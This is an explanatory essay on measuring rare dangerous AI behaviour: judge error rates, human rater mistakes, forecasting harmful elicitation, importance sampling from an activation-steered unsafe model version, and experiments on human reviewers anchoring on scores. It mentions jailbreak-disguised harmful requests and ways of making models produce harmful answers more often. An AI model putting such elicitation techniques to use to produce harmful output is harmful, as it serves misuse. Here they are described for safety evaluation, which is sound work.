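The judge and the annotators agreed on 90.8% of responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.811. Lin and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 3 in 500, but the 500 include responses that the annotators labelled safe. The judge missed 3 of the 186 responses labelled unsafe, or 1.6%, so its sensitivity was 98.4%. It correctly classified 271 of the 314 responses labelled safe, so its specificity was 86.3%.

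These figures describe a sample in which 37% of responses were unsafe. In the running example, where 0.1% of the 100,000 transcripts are dangerous, the same judge would flag about 13,800 transcripts, and about one flag in 140 would be correct. High agreement on a sample with many unsafe responses doesn't mean a judge's flags can be trusted when danger is rare.

Lin and colleagues also stratified the sample, dividing the responses into groups and drawing cases from each. The groups were five models, with and without the defence, plus two kinds of attack on one of the models. The judge may be more accurate on some groups than others. Suppose it raises false alarms on 5% of harmless responses in one group and 20% in another, and the sample has equal numbers of harmless responses from each. The pooled rate is 12.5%. If 90% of the harmless responses in actual use belong to the first group and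 the rest to the second, the rate in actual use is 6.5%. To estimate that rate, the developer has to weight each group's rate by its share of the harmless responses in actual use.

Reweighting is even more important when the sample is grouped by the judge's own labels. Suppose people draw 250 flagged and 250 unflagged transcripts from the 100,000. About 229 of the flagged ones will be harmless, as will nearly all the unflagged ones, so specificity appears to be 250 in 479, or 52%. But each flagged transcript in the sample represents about 4 in the full set, and each unflagged one represents about 396. Applying those weights gives the correct specificity of 99%.

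However, weights can't make up for a lack of cases. About 97% of such samples contain no unflagged dangerous transcript, so the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If a sample contained one, that transcript would count as 396 and reduce the estimate to about 19%.

Lin and colleagues found that all 43 false alarms had the same cause. The model had refused and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous, and the judge had reacted to the topic. They conclude that their automated scores are upper limits on the true rate. On average, a judge with these error rates overstates any true rate below about 89%. But the three misses show that the judge can also err in the other direction, and the conclusion may not hold for a new model or attack on which it misses more.

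### When the human labels are wrong

All of these calculations treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption openly, saying that either people agree or a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. This assumption is strong when danger is rare, because people can raise false alarms too.

Suppose each human rater wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless transcripts as dangerous and misses 10% of the dangerous ones. A rater who read all 100,000 would label about 590 as dangerous, and 500 of those would be harmless. Two such raters, making independent mistakes, would agree on 99% of transcripts. Nearly all of that agreement would be on harmless transcripts and would be expected by chance, so their kappa would be only 0.14.

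A majority vote among three raters helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. The vote would then mislabel only about 7 or 8 harmless transcripts as dangerous and miss about 3% of the dangerous ones. But an ambiguous transcript may mislead all three raters in the same way, and then the vote doesn't help.

Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the written standard differently, not because any of them made a mistake. Each reading gives a different "true" rate. A developer can report the rate under a strict reading and a lenient one. If both are below the limit, the disagreement doesn't affect the release.

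When an automated judge and human raters disagree, it can also be unclear which is wrong. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the safety of responses. On 500 samples, its safety labels agreed with those of three other automated judges 84% to 92% of the time on average. On 152 samples with human labels, it was significantly stricter than the human raters. Hashemzadeh and colleagues call their judge conservative, as Lin and colleagues do theirs. That is reasonable if the humans were right, but if they were too lenient, correcting the judge towards their labels would remove real warnings. Agreement with other automated judges doesn't settle this, because language models may share the same faults.

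Some methods require less exact knowledge of the judge's errors. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the danger rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. They choose the values that make the observed human and judge labels most probable, but restrict the sensitivity and false-alarm rate to ranges estimated from the human-labelled cases. Each range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, and it narrows as people label more cases.

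This makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but biases it somewhat if the true error rates fall outside the limits. The basic method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence and set separate limits for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

These gains don't solve the problem of estimating danger when it is rare. If a judge raises 5 false alarms on 500 harmless cases, the estimated range for its false-alarm rate is about 0.7% to 1.8%. If it also catches 90% of dangerous cases and flags 1.089% of all cases, the danger rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.5%. Shen and colleagues also treat the human labels as correct, so their method accounts for uncertainty about the judge but not about the raters.

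A developer can calculate a cruder upper limit with even less information. Even if every flag were correct, the true rate could not exceed the flagged share divided by the sensitivity. A developer who is confident only that the judge catches at least 80% of dangerous transcripts can conclude that the rate is at most 1.36%. If the developer would tolerate the behaviour in 2% of transcripts, it can stop labelling.

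### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

For the most harmful behaviours, the acceptable rate may be far below what a few thousand labels can measure. One way to estimate lower rates is to get more information from each test prompt. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones among many more prompts. Most of its authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

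Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the most dangerous 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 1,000, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 1 in 100. These probabilities are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent shrank by a third when the group became ten times smaller. If the pattern continues, the next two exponents are −1.33 and −0.89. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

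Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it, and extend the line to get the forecast. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms, and for one of them, the Gumbel form, this relationship is approximately linear.

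The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more worrying than ones that are too high, because a developer might release a model based on them.

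A factor of ten is a large error near a release threshold, so the forecasts are better for showing that a danger may appear than for measuring it. Jones and colleagues list several limits. They never forecast further than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Ten prompts determine the line, so a different test set can give a different forecast. They also assume the public will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but attackers change their prompts when they learn what works.

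Most of these misuse experiments measured the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword in it. This avoids the false alarms of an automated judge, but measuring only the full sentence misses every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for keywords, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

### Making harmful answers more common

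Importance sampling also measures how often a prompt produces harmful answers, but it doesn't wait for them to occur naturally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first make an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

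weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to give those answers. Of 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. Their total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

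Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by activation steering, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations as it generates text. They get the pattern by subtracting the average activations on safe examples from the average on unsafe ones. The unsafe version must resemble the original, or a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate. So they blend the two models' predictions, or use the unsafe version to begin an answer and the original to finish it.

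They tested five models on 313 harmful requests and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling. For rates near 1 in 10,000, 500 samples per request were enough. A single answer to each request revealed little. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

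An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so its false alarms affect this result too. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each. The 74% figure therefore depends heavily on how often the judge flags harmless answers. Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate only of how often the judge would call answers harmful, which may differ from how often they are harmful. But it also makes human checking more practical, because for a few critical prompts, people could read all 500 samples and apply the weights to their own labels.

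The method also requires the probability of each answer under both models and the ability to alter the model's activations, which outside testers usually don't have. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does, most runs will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low, even though it is right on average across many runs.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the rate of dangerous behaviour by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate in public use. They therefore combine their estimates with extreme value theory to predict the risk from prompts they haven't tested. This assumes that the new prompts resemble the tested ones and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in public use. A developer can check these assumptions only against rates observed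 after release.

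## Laboratory experiments on people who are shown a score

When researchers correct for an automated judge's errors, they assume that people labeled the calibration cases correctly and that the judge did not influence them. Experimenters can test both assumptions by giving people a task with known answers, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, showing some of them a computer's answer, and counting the mistakes. They can therefore tell whether an adjustment improved a score or made it worse.

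### People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI system did alone, and people did with the system's help. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person received the AI system's answer and then made the final decision, much like a reviewer who sees an automated safety score.

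The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). A developer who compares aided reviewers only with unaided ones might therefore see a large benefit and miss that the unadjusted score was better still.

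The result varied with the type of task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People choose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| People create something open-ended | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| People alone outperform AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone outperforms people alone | −0.54 |

One team used the same experimental design for several tasks, including detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. Their AI system was 73% accurate on both. On the reviews, people were about 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the system's help, still below the system's own accuracy. On the birds, they were about 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help, better than either people or the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task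 are also good at telling when to trust the AI system.

Labelling a transcript as safe or unsafe is a choice among fixed options, and in tasks of that kind, giving people the final say made results worse on average. The last two rows of the table are more useful to a developer than this average, because the developer can test whether the reviewers or the judge are more accurate on transcripts whose correct labels are already settled before letting reviewers change the judge's labels. The table's comparison is harsh because the analysis picks the better performer after the results are in, while a developer has to pick in advance and may pick wrongly.

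Most of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that searches for new experiments on generative AI, reads them and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the October 2026 results, which cover 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI system alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are provisional, but the results agree in direction with those of the earlier analysis.

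Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having both do all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of the task. Their average gain was 0.22, which could easily be chance, but the 2026 analysis also found better results with some division of labour. Neither analysis shows that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments that did so may have differed from the others in other ways. In a safety review, the judge might sort the transcripts while people examine logs that the judge isn't given.

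### Anchoring on a risk score

People can lose accuracy by following a score too closely or by departing from it at the wrong times. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested for both errors in a task based on American bail hearings. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. About 30% of the released defendants in their data had done so. They then recruited 554 people on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each read 25 short defendant profiles and estimated the same risk. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

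Because both groups judged the same defendants, Green and Chen could measure the score's influence on each estimate:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it).

If the score is 20%, people who don't see it estimate a defendant's risk at 40%, and people who do see it estimate 30%, the score's influence is 0.5. This is the score's weight in an average of the score and the estimate people make without it, measured across groups instead of within one person.

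Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score did. Those who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. The score raised their estimates 25.9% more for black defendants than for white ones, and their estimates were 36.4% more likely to exceed the score when the defendant was black.

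Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* added a task about loan applications and varied how participants saw and used the score. Almost every version made predictions more accurate than having no score. In every version, however, participants failed to rely more on the score when it was more accurate and failed to judge their own accuracy well. This is a serious problem for overrides, which help only if the reviewer can tell which scores are wrong. It also means a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that her override is correct.

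### Annotators who see a model's label

Anchoring is more harmful when people's labels are also used to evaluate the model that influenced them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccines. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

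Without seeing the suggestions, the majority of workers agreed with 40% of the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had suggested. When workers saw them, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions didn't save time, although workers felt more confident that they understood the task.

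Schroeder and colleagues then treated the majority labels as the truth and graded GPT-4 against them. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect model. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. One theme, basing decisions on data, applied to 4 excerpts in the unaided labels and 19 in the influenced ones. People who have seen a model's answers therefore can't grade it fairly. The unaided labels were not necessarily better, though, because the themes were subjective and workers often disagreed.

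A safety team would make the same mistake by showing annotators the judge's labels while they build a calibration sample. In the earlier example, the judge raises five false alarms on 500 harmless cases. If annotators accept two of those as dangerous, the corrected danger rate is about 0.54% instead of 0.1%, which is enough to hold back a safe model when the limit is 0.5%. Accepting the judge's misses as harmless does less damage. If annotators accepted four misses among 50 dangerous cases, the corrected rate would fall only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

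Experts also anchor on the answers they are shown. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 conditions were present. Eleven saw an AI system's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the answers and could revise. When the system flagged a condition, 71% of final diagnoses agreed with it among radiologists who saw the answers from the start, compared with 65% among those who recorded a diagnosis first.

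Both groups saw the system's confidence as a percentage, with a red triangle at 60% or above. Among radiologists who saw everything at once, the chance of diagnosing a condition jumped by 24 percentage points at that threshold, compared with 11 points among those who made their own judgment first. The evidence is almost the same at 59% confidence as at 61%, so most of the jump came from the triangle. Reviewers who see a judge's probability along with a safe-or-unsafe label are likely to react to the label itself.

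Radiologists showed almost no anchoring on conditions that needed immediate care. They diagnosed 67% of flagged critical conditions when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they made their own judgment first. For other conditions the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing their other results, so it is tentative, but it may mean that people think harder when a mistake is dangerous, which would be encouraging for safety review.

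### When people refuse to use a score

People can also give a score too little weight. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict students' results on a standardised test and paid them more for accuracy. Participants chose beforehand whether to use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew made errors. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points.

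People were about as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts by only 2 points as when they could change them by more. Those who could make changes also predicted more accurately, mainly because more of them stayed close to the model, which predicted better than they did. Allowing changes therefore helped, though the changes themselves may not have improved the forecasts.

A developer could apply this by letting reviewers move a risk estimate within a narrow band without special permission. Reviewers who might otherwise ignore a score would then have a reason to start from it. But a narrow band is dangerous when a test has failed outright. If a software fault made a capable model look incapable, moving its score by 2 points would not correct the decision, so the developer would need a separate procedure for discarding a score. The model in the experiment also beat most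 participants on a task with known answers, whereas nobody has shown that a safety score predicts harm better than its reviewers do.

### Searching for something rare

Reviewers who don't follow a judge's labels still have to notice the dangerous transcripts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to inspecting luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become less willing to report a target.

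Radiologists, like volunteers, miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added breast X-rays with known diagnoses to the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% in a session where half the X-rays showed cancer.

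Some misses in simpler experiments were slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets nearly vanished when people could take back their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder displays people often still missed rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. Brief retraining worked better in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007). The researchers interrupted the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. This kept people alert when targets became rare again.

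In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, about 8% of the flagged transcripts are dangerous, which is close to the rate in the middle condition of the 2005 experiment. About 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts is dangerous, a hundredth of the rate in the hardest condition. So people are probably worst at reviewing unflagged transcripts for dangerous ones that the judge missed.

A clean check is less reassuring when the reviewer can miss dangerous transcripts. If a reviewer who misses nothing reads 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and finds no dangerous ones, the 95% upper limit on the dangerous share is 0.1%, or about 99 transcripts among all the unflagged ones. For a reviewer who would miss 30% of the dangerous transcripts, the 3,000 count as only 2,100, and the limit rises to about 141. For one who would miss half, it rises to about 198.

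Other evidence supports the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. In another version, people assessed research proposals, and as unethical ones became rarer, they began to reject proposals they would previously have accepted. A reviewer who rarely sees dangerous answers might similarly start to label mildly questionable ones as dangerous, which would raise the score.

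*Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) explains part of the difference. When people learned after each answer whether it was correct, they became stricter about what counted as a rare target, but without that feedback they became looser. Transcript reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so they may drift towards false alarms on borderline cases. They can still overlook one harmful step in a long log, which is closer to missing a tool in a cluttered picture. Reading is slower than glancing at a picture, so the miss rates from visual search are at best a rough guide.

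### Judging before seeing the score

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the score. Among the veterinary radiologists, this reduced agreement with the AI system but did not improve accuracy. Those who judged first assessed 90% of the conditions correctly, compared with 91% for those who saw the system's answers immediately, a difference well within the margin of error. The AI system alone assessed 94% correctly.

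The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the system's output, and they kept their original answer in about 95% of the cases where the system disagreed. Recording their judgment first freed them from the system's influence, but it also seems to have committed them to their own answer. Judging first didn't take longer overall.

Fogliato and colleagues separated the cases that the AI system got right from those it got wrong, for conditions on which radiologists usually agree. Seeing the system's answer at once, rather than after making their own judgement, raised radiologists' accuracy from 94% to 96% when the system was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. These figures suggest that judging first is better only if the system is wrong more than a third of the time, though this threshold is only a rough guide because the differences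 are small. But more than nine in ten flags on rare behaviour can be false alarms, so the case for judging first is much stronger for transcripts flagged in this way than it was in the X-ray study.

Experiments with lay participants had similarly modest results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen found participants' predictions improved only marginally when they made an estimate first, and that a similar experiment with risk scores found no difference in accuracy and no anchoring.

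Even so, recording a person's judgment before showing them the score is useful for measuring an automated judge, because the person's label stays independent of the judge's, whether or not this makes it more accurate. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label multilingual text by attributes of the speaker, reveals a language model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own. The model identified some examples that the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. A safety team could likewise keep each reviewer's first and revised labels, using the first to estimate the judge's error rates and the revised ones to count dangerous transcripts.

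### Forced reflection

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion. The 199 participants chose ingredients to swap to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants in these groups were significantly less likely to follow wrong suggestions than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

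This made participants more accurate when the AI system was wrong, rather than only less likely to agree with it. Forced reflection may not improve every review, because a person who has learned to hesitate may also reject correct suggestions. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and reviewers with hundreds of transcripts to read and a release date to meet might look for ways around those designs.

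### Hiding the judge's scores in the final review

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) hid automated scores from people while building HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 answers that models gave to harmful requests. Many of the requests were disguised to get past the models' safeguards. One annotator and two language models each scored every answer from 1 to 10 for danger. If the highest and lowest of the three scores were more than 2 points apart, two more annotators reviewed the answer without seeing the models' scores.

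Hiding the scores protects the second review from the kind of anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured. Lin, Shen and colleagues did not compare this review with one in which annotators could see the scores, so it is unknown whether hiding them made the labels more accurate.

The models still influence the labels because their scores determine which answers get a second review. Suppose an annotator gives a dangerous answer 3 out of 10. If one of the models gives it 8, two more people read it and can correct the mistake. If the models give it 3 and 4, it keeps the wrong label. The second review can therefore correct only the human mistakes that the models didn't share. This matters because GPT-4o was one of the two models used to select answers for review, and the researchers later graded it as a judge against the finished labels. Sending a random sample of undisputed answers to the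 second review would show how many shared mistakes remain.

### Feedback and practice

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when a score is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers.

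When people got feedback, they did slightly better with AI than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.12. Without feedback, they did worse, by 0.17. The difference was larger when the AI system also explained its answers. People then did better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it, perhaps because feedback can teach them which explanations to trust. The gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and no study had assigned feedback at random, so the link between feedback and performance may have another cause.

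Developers can give reviewers feedback on their labels but not on decisions to withhold a model. For labels, they can have specialists settle the correct label for each transcript in a set and then tell reviewers how they did.

### What short tasks with lay participants leave out

In Green and Chen's bail experiment, the profiles contained the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender. Participants had almost no chance of having useful information that the model lacked, so it isn't surprising that they failed to beat it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, that experiments simplify the information available to real judges. A judge in court may learn of a gang tattoo that no database records, but may also react to a defendant's manner, which may mean nothing. A safety reviewer who reads complete logs likewise has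 more useful information than the bail participants had, and also more distractions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about reviewers who see the same transcripts as the automated judge than about reviewers who have additional material.

Harmful cases were also far more common in these tasks than in most safety tests, so no participant had to stay alert through a thousand harmless cases to find one that mattered. About 30% of the defendants broke the terms of their release, and 7% of the possible conditions were present in the X-rays.

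Experience could change the results in either direction. After months with the same automated judge, a reviewer may have learned that it wrongly scores refusals on sensitive topics as harmful, or she may have stopped checking it. Averages over a 30-case session can't show these changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) records whether each study took explicit steps to measure them.

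Participants also had little to lose. Those in Green and Chen's study could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy, and no participants had a reason to prefer a low score to a high one. A safety reviewer may have colleagues waiting to release the model, an employer that loses revenue with each week of delay, and shares in the company. Researchers could imitate some of these incentives by paying participants more when they approve a case and checking whether they start finding more faults in high scores than in low ones.

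## Randomised trials in courts, child protection and university admissions

Researchers have run trials that randomly vary the scores that judges, social workers and admissions officers see when making decisions with real consequences. Laboratory experiments have the advantage that experimenters know the right answers, whereas a court often can't find out whether a decision was right.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

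Court records show whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a detained defendant would have committed one if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and a developer also faces it when it withholds a model. It makes simple comparisons misleading. A judge who releases half as many people as her colleague will probably see fewer crimes, even if she chooses whom to release by tossing a coin, and no statistics will show how many people she detained needlessly.

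Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to measure part of what selective labels hide. Suppose a court randomly chooses the cases in which the judge sees a risk score. Call a case harmless if the person would do no harm after release. Every harmless case ends in either a harmless release or a needless hold, so in each group

share of harmless cases = harmless releases + needless holds.

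Because the court assigned the cases at random, this share is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Setting the two sums equal and rearranging them gives

needless holds with the score − needless holds without it = harmless releases without the score − harmless releases with it.

The court can observe everything on the right-hand side. Any fall in harmless releases is therefore an equal rise in needless holds. With 1,000 invented cases in each group, the results might look like this:

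| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Harmless releases | 760 | 720 | −40 |
| All holds | 200 | 250 | +50 |
| Needless holds | unknown | unknown | +40 |
| All errors | unknown | unknown | +30 |

The score prevented 10 harmful releases and caused 40 needless holds, which raised the error rate by 3 percentage points. The error rate itself is unknown because anywhere from none to all of the 200 holds made without the score may have been needless. The rate without the score is therefore between 4% and 24%. The rate with the score is 3 points higher at every point in that range, so it is between 7% and 27%.

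A score can lead to more errors and still improve decisions. If a needless hold is c times as bad as a harmful release, the score in this example changes total harm by −10 + 40c. It makes decisions worse if the two mistakes are equally bad, but improves them if a harmful release is more than four times as bad as a needless hold.

Besides random assignment, the method requires that the score affect a person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This condition fails if a judge tells a defendant his score and the warning changes what he does. Seeing a score in one case also must not change the judge's decisions in other cases. The method defines an error by what a person would do if released. If someone would commit a crime whatever the judge decided, holding him counts as correct even though it does not prevent the crime.

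### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. In the trial, the judge saw the ratings and the recommendation in a randomly selected half of cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

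When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in just over 30% of cases. When the judge saw it, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, and the judge overrode it in 232 of 948 cases, or 24%. In 162 of those overrides, or about 70%, the judge was more lenient than the formula, granting a signature bond where it recommended cash bail.

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy on any of the three outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the formula recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. They found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly. In the journal version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) describe the results as an illustration of the method, because the results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

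About 25% of people in the sample committed a new crime, 18% missed a court date and 5% committed a new violent crime. Violent crime is the closest of the three in frequency to the rare harms that matter in AI releases, though it is still far more common. With about 945 cases in each group, a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%. It would probably miss a fall of a quarter, even though that would still be valuable.

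### Why the score alone can only be bounded

A developer who wants to know whether people improve on an unadjusted score has to compare their decisions with decisions that follow the score every time. The Dane County trial had no group of defendants whose cases were decided by the formula alone. Researchers can still work out much of what would have happened in such a group, because they know what the formula recommended in every case.

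Following the formula would have changed the decision only where the judge disagreed with it, which happened in 284 cases in the group without the score. In 195 of these, the judge released people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court could observe what they did. In the other 89, the judge demanded cash bail from people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done without cash bail.

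Suppose that 49 of the 195, about a quarter, committed a new crime, which is the rate in the whole sample. Following the formula would then have meant 49 fewer harmful releases but 146 needless demands for bail. The remaining uncertainty is about the other 89:

| If the 89 people were | Change in needless bail | Change in harmful releases | Change in all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless | +57 | −49 | +8 |
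| All harmful | +146 | +40 | +186 |

On any assumption, always following the formula would have caused more needless bail, but it might have led to either more or fewer harmful releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues' actual results had the same pattern, with substantially more needless bail under the formula alone and no clear difference in harmful releases. Their bounds also use the group in which the judge saw the recommendation. Fewer outcomes were hidden in that group because the judge demanded cash bail from only 70 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond.

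Whether the judge was better than the formula depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a missed court date or a new crime. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's own decisions were preferable if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. For new violent crimes the threshold was only 0.35, so the judge was preferable unless a violent crime is more than about three times as bad as needless bail. This threshold is lower partly because violent crime is rare, so most of the extra bail that a harsh formula recommends is for people who would not have committed a violent crime.

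Outside those ratios the result was ambiguous, and the data did not favour the formula at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. If a harmful AI release is 50 times as bad as a needless hold, the equivalent ratio is 0.02, well within the ambiguous range. The trial is good evidence that a person can correct a score that is too harsh, but it does not show whether those corrections are worthwhile when harmful releases are so much worse than needless holds.

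Researchers can do the same calculation for any rule they can apply to old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, Meta's language model, the facts that the scoring system uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

### Child-protection teams in Colorado

Showing social workers a score had better effects in a trial that Grimon and Mills ran with a child-protection agency in Colorado (*Better Together?*, 2026). Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. They had only minutes for each report and investigated about 30%. For a randomly chosen set of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 estimating how likely the child was to enter foster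 care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months.

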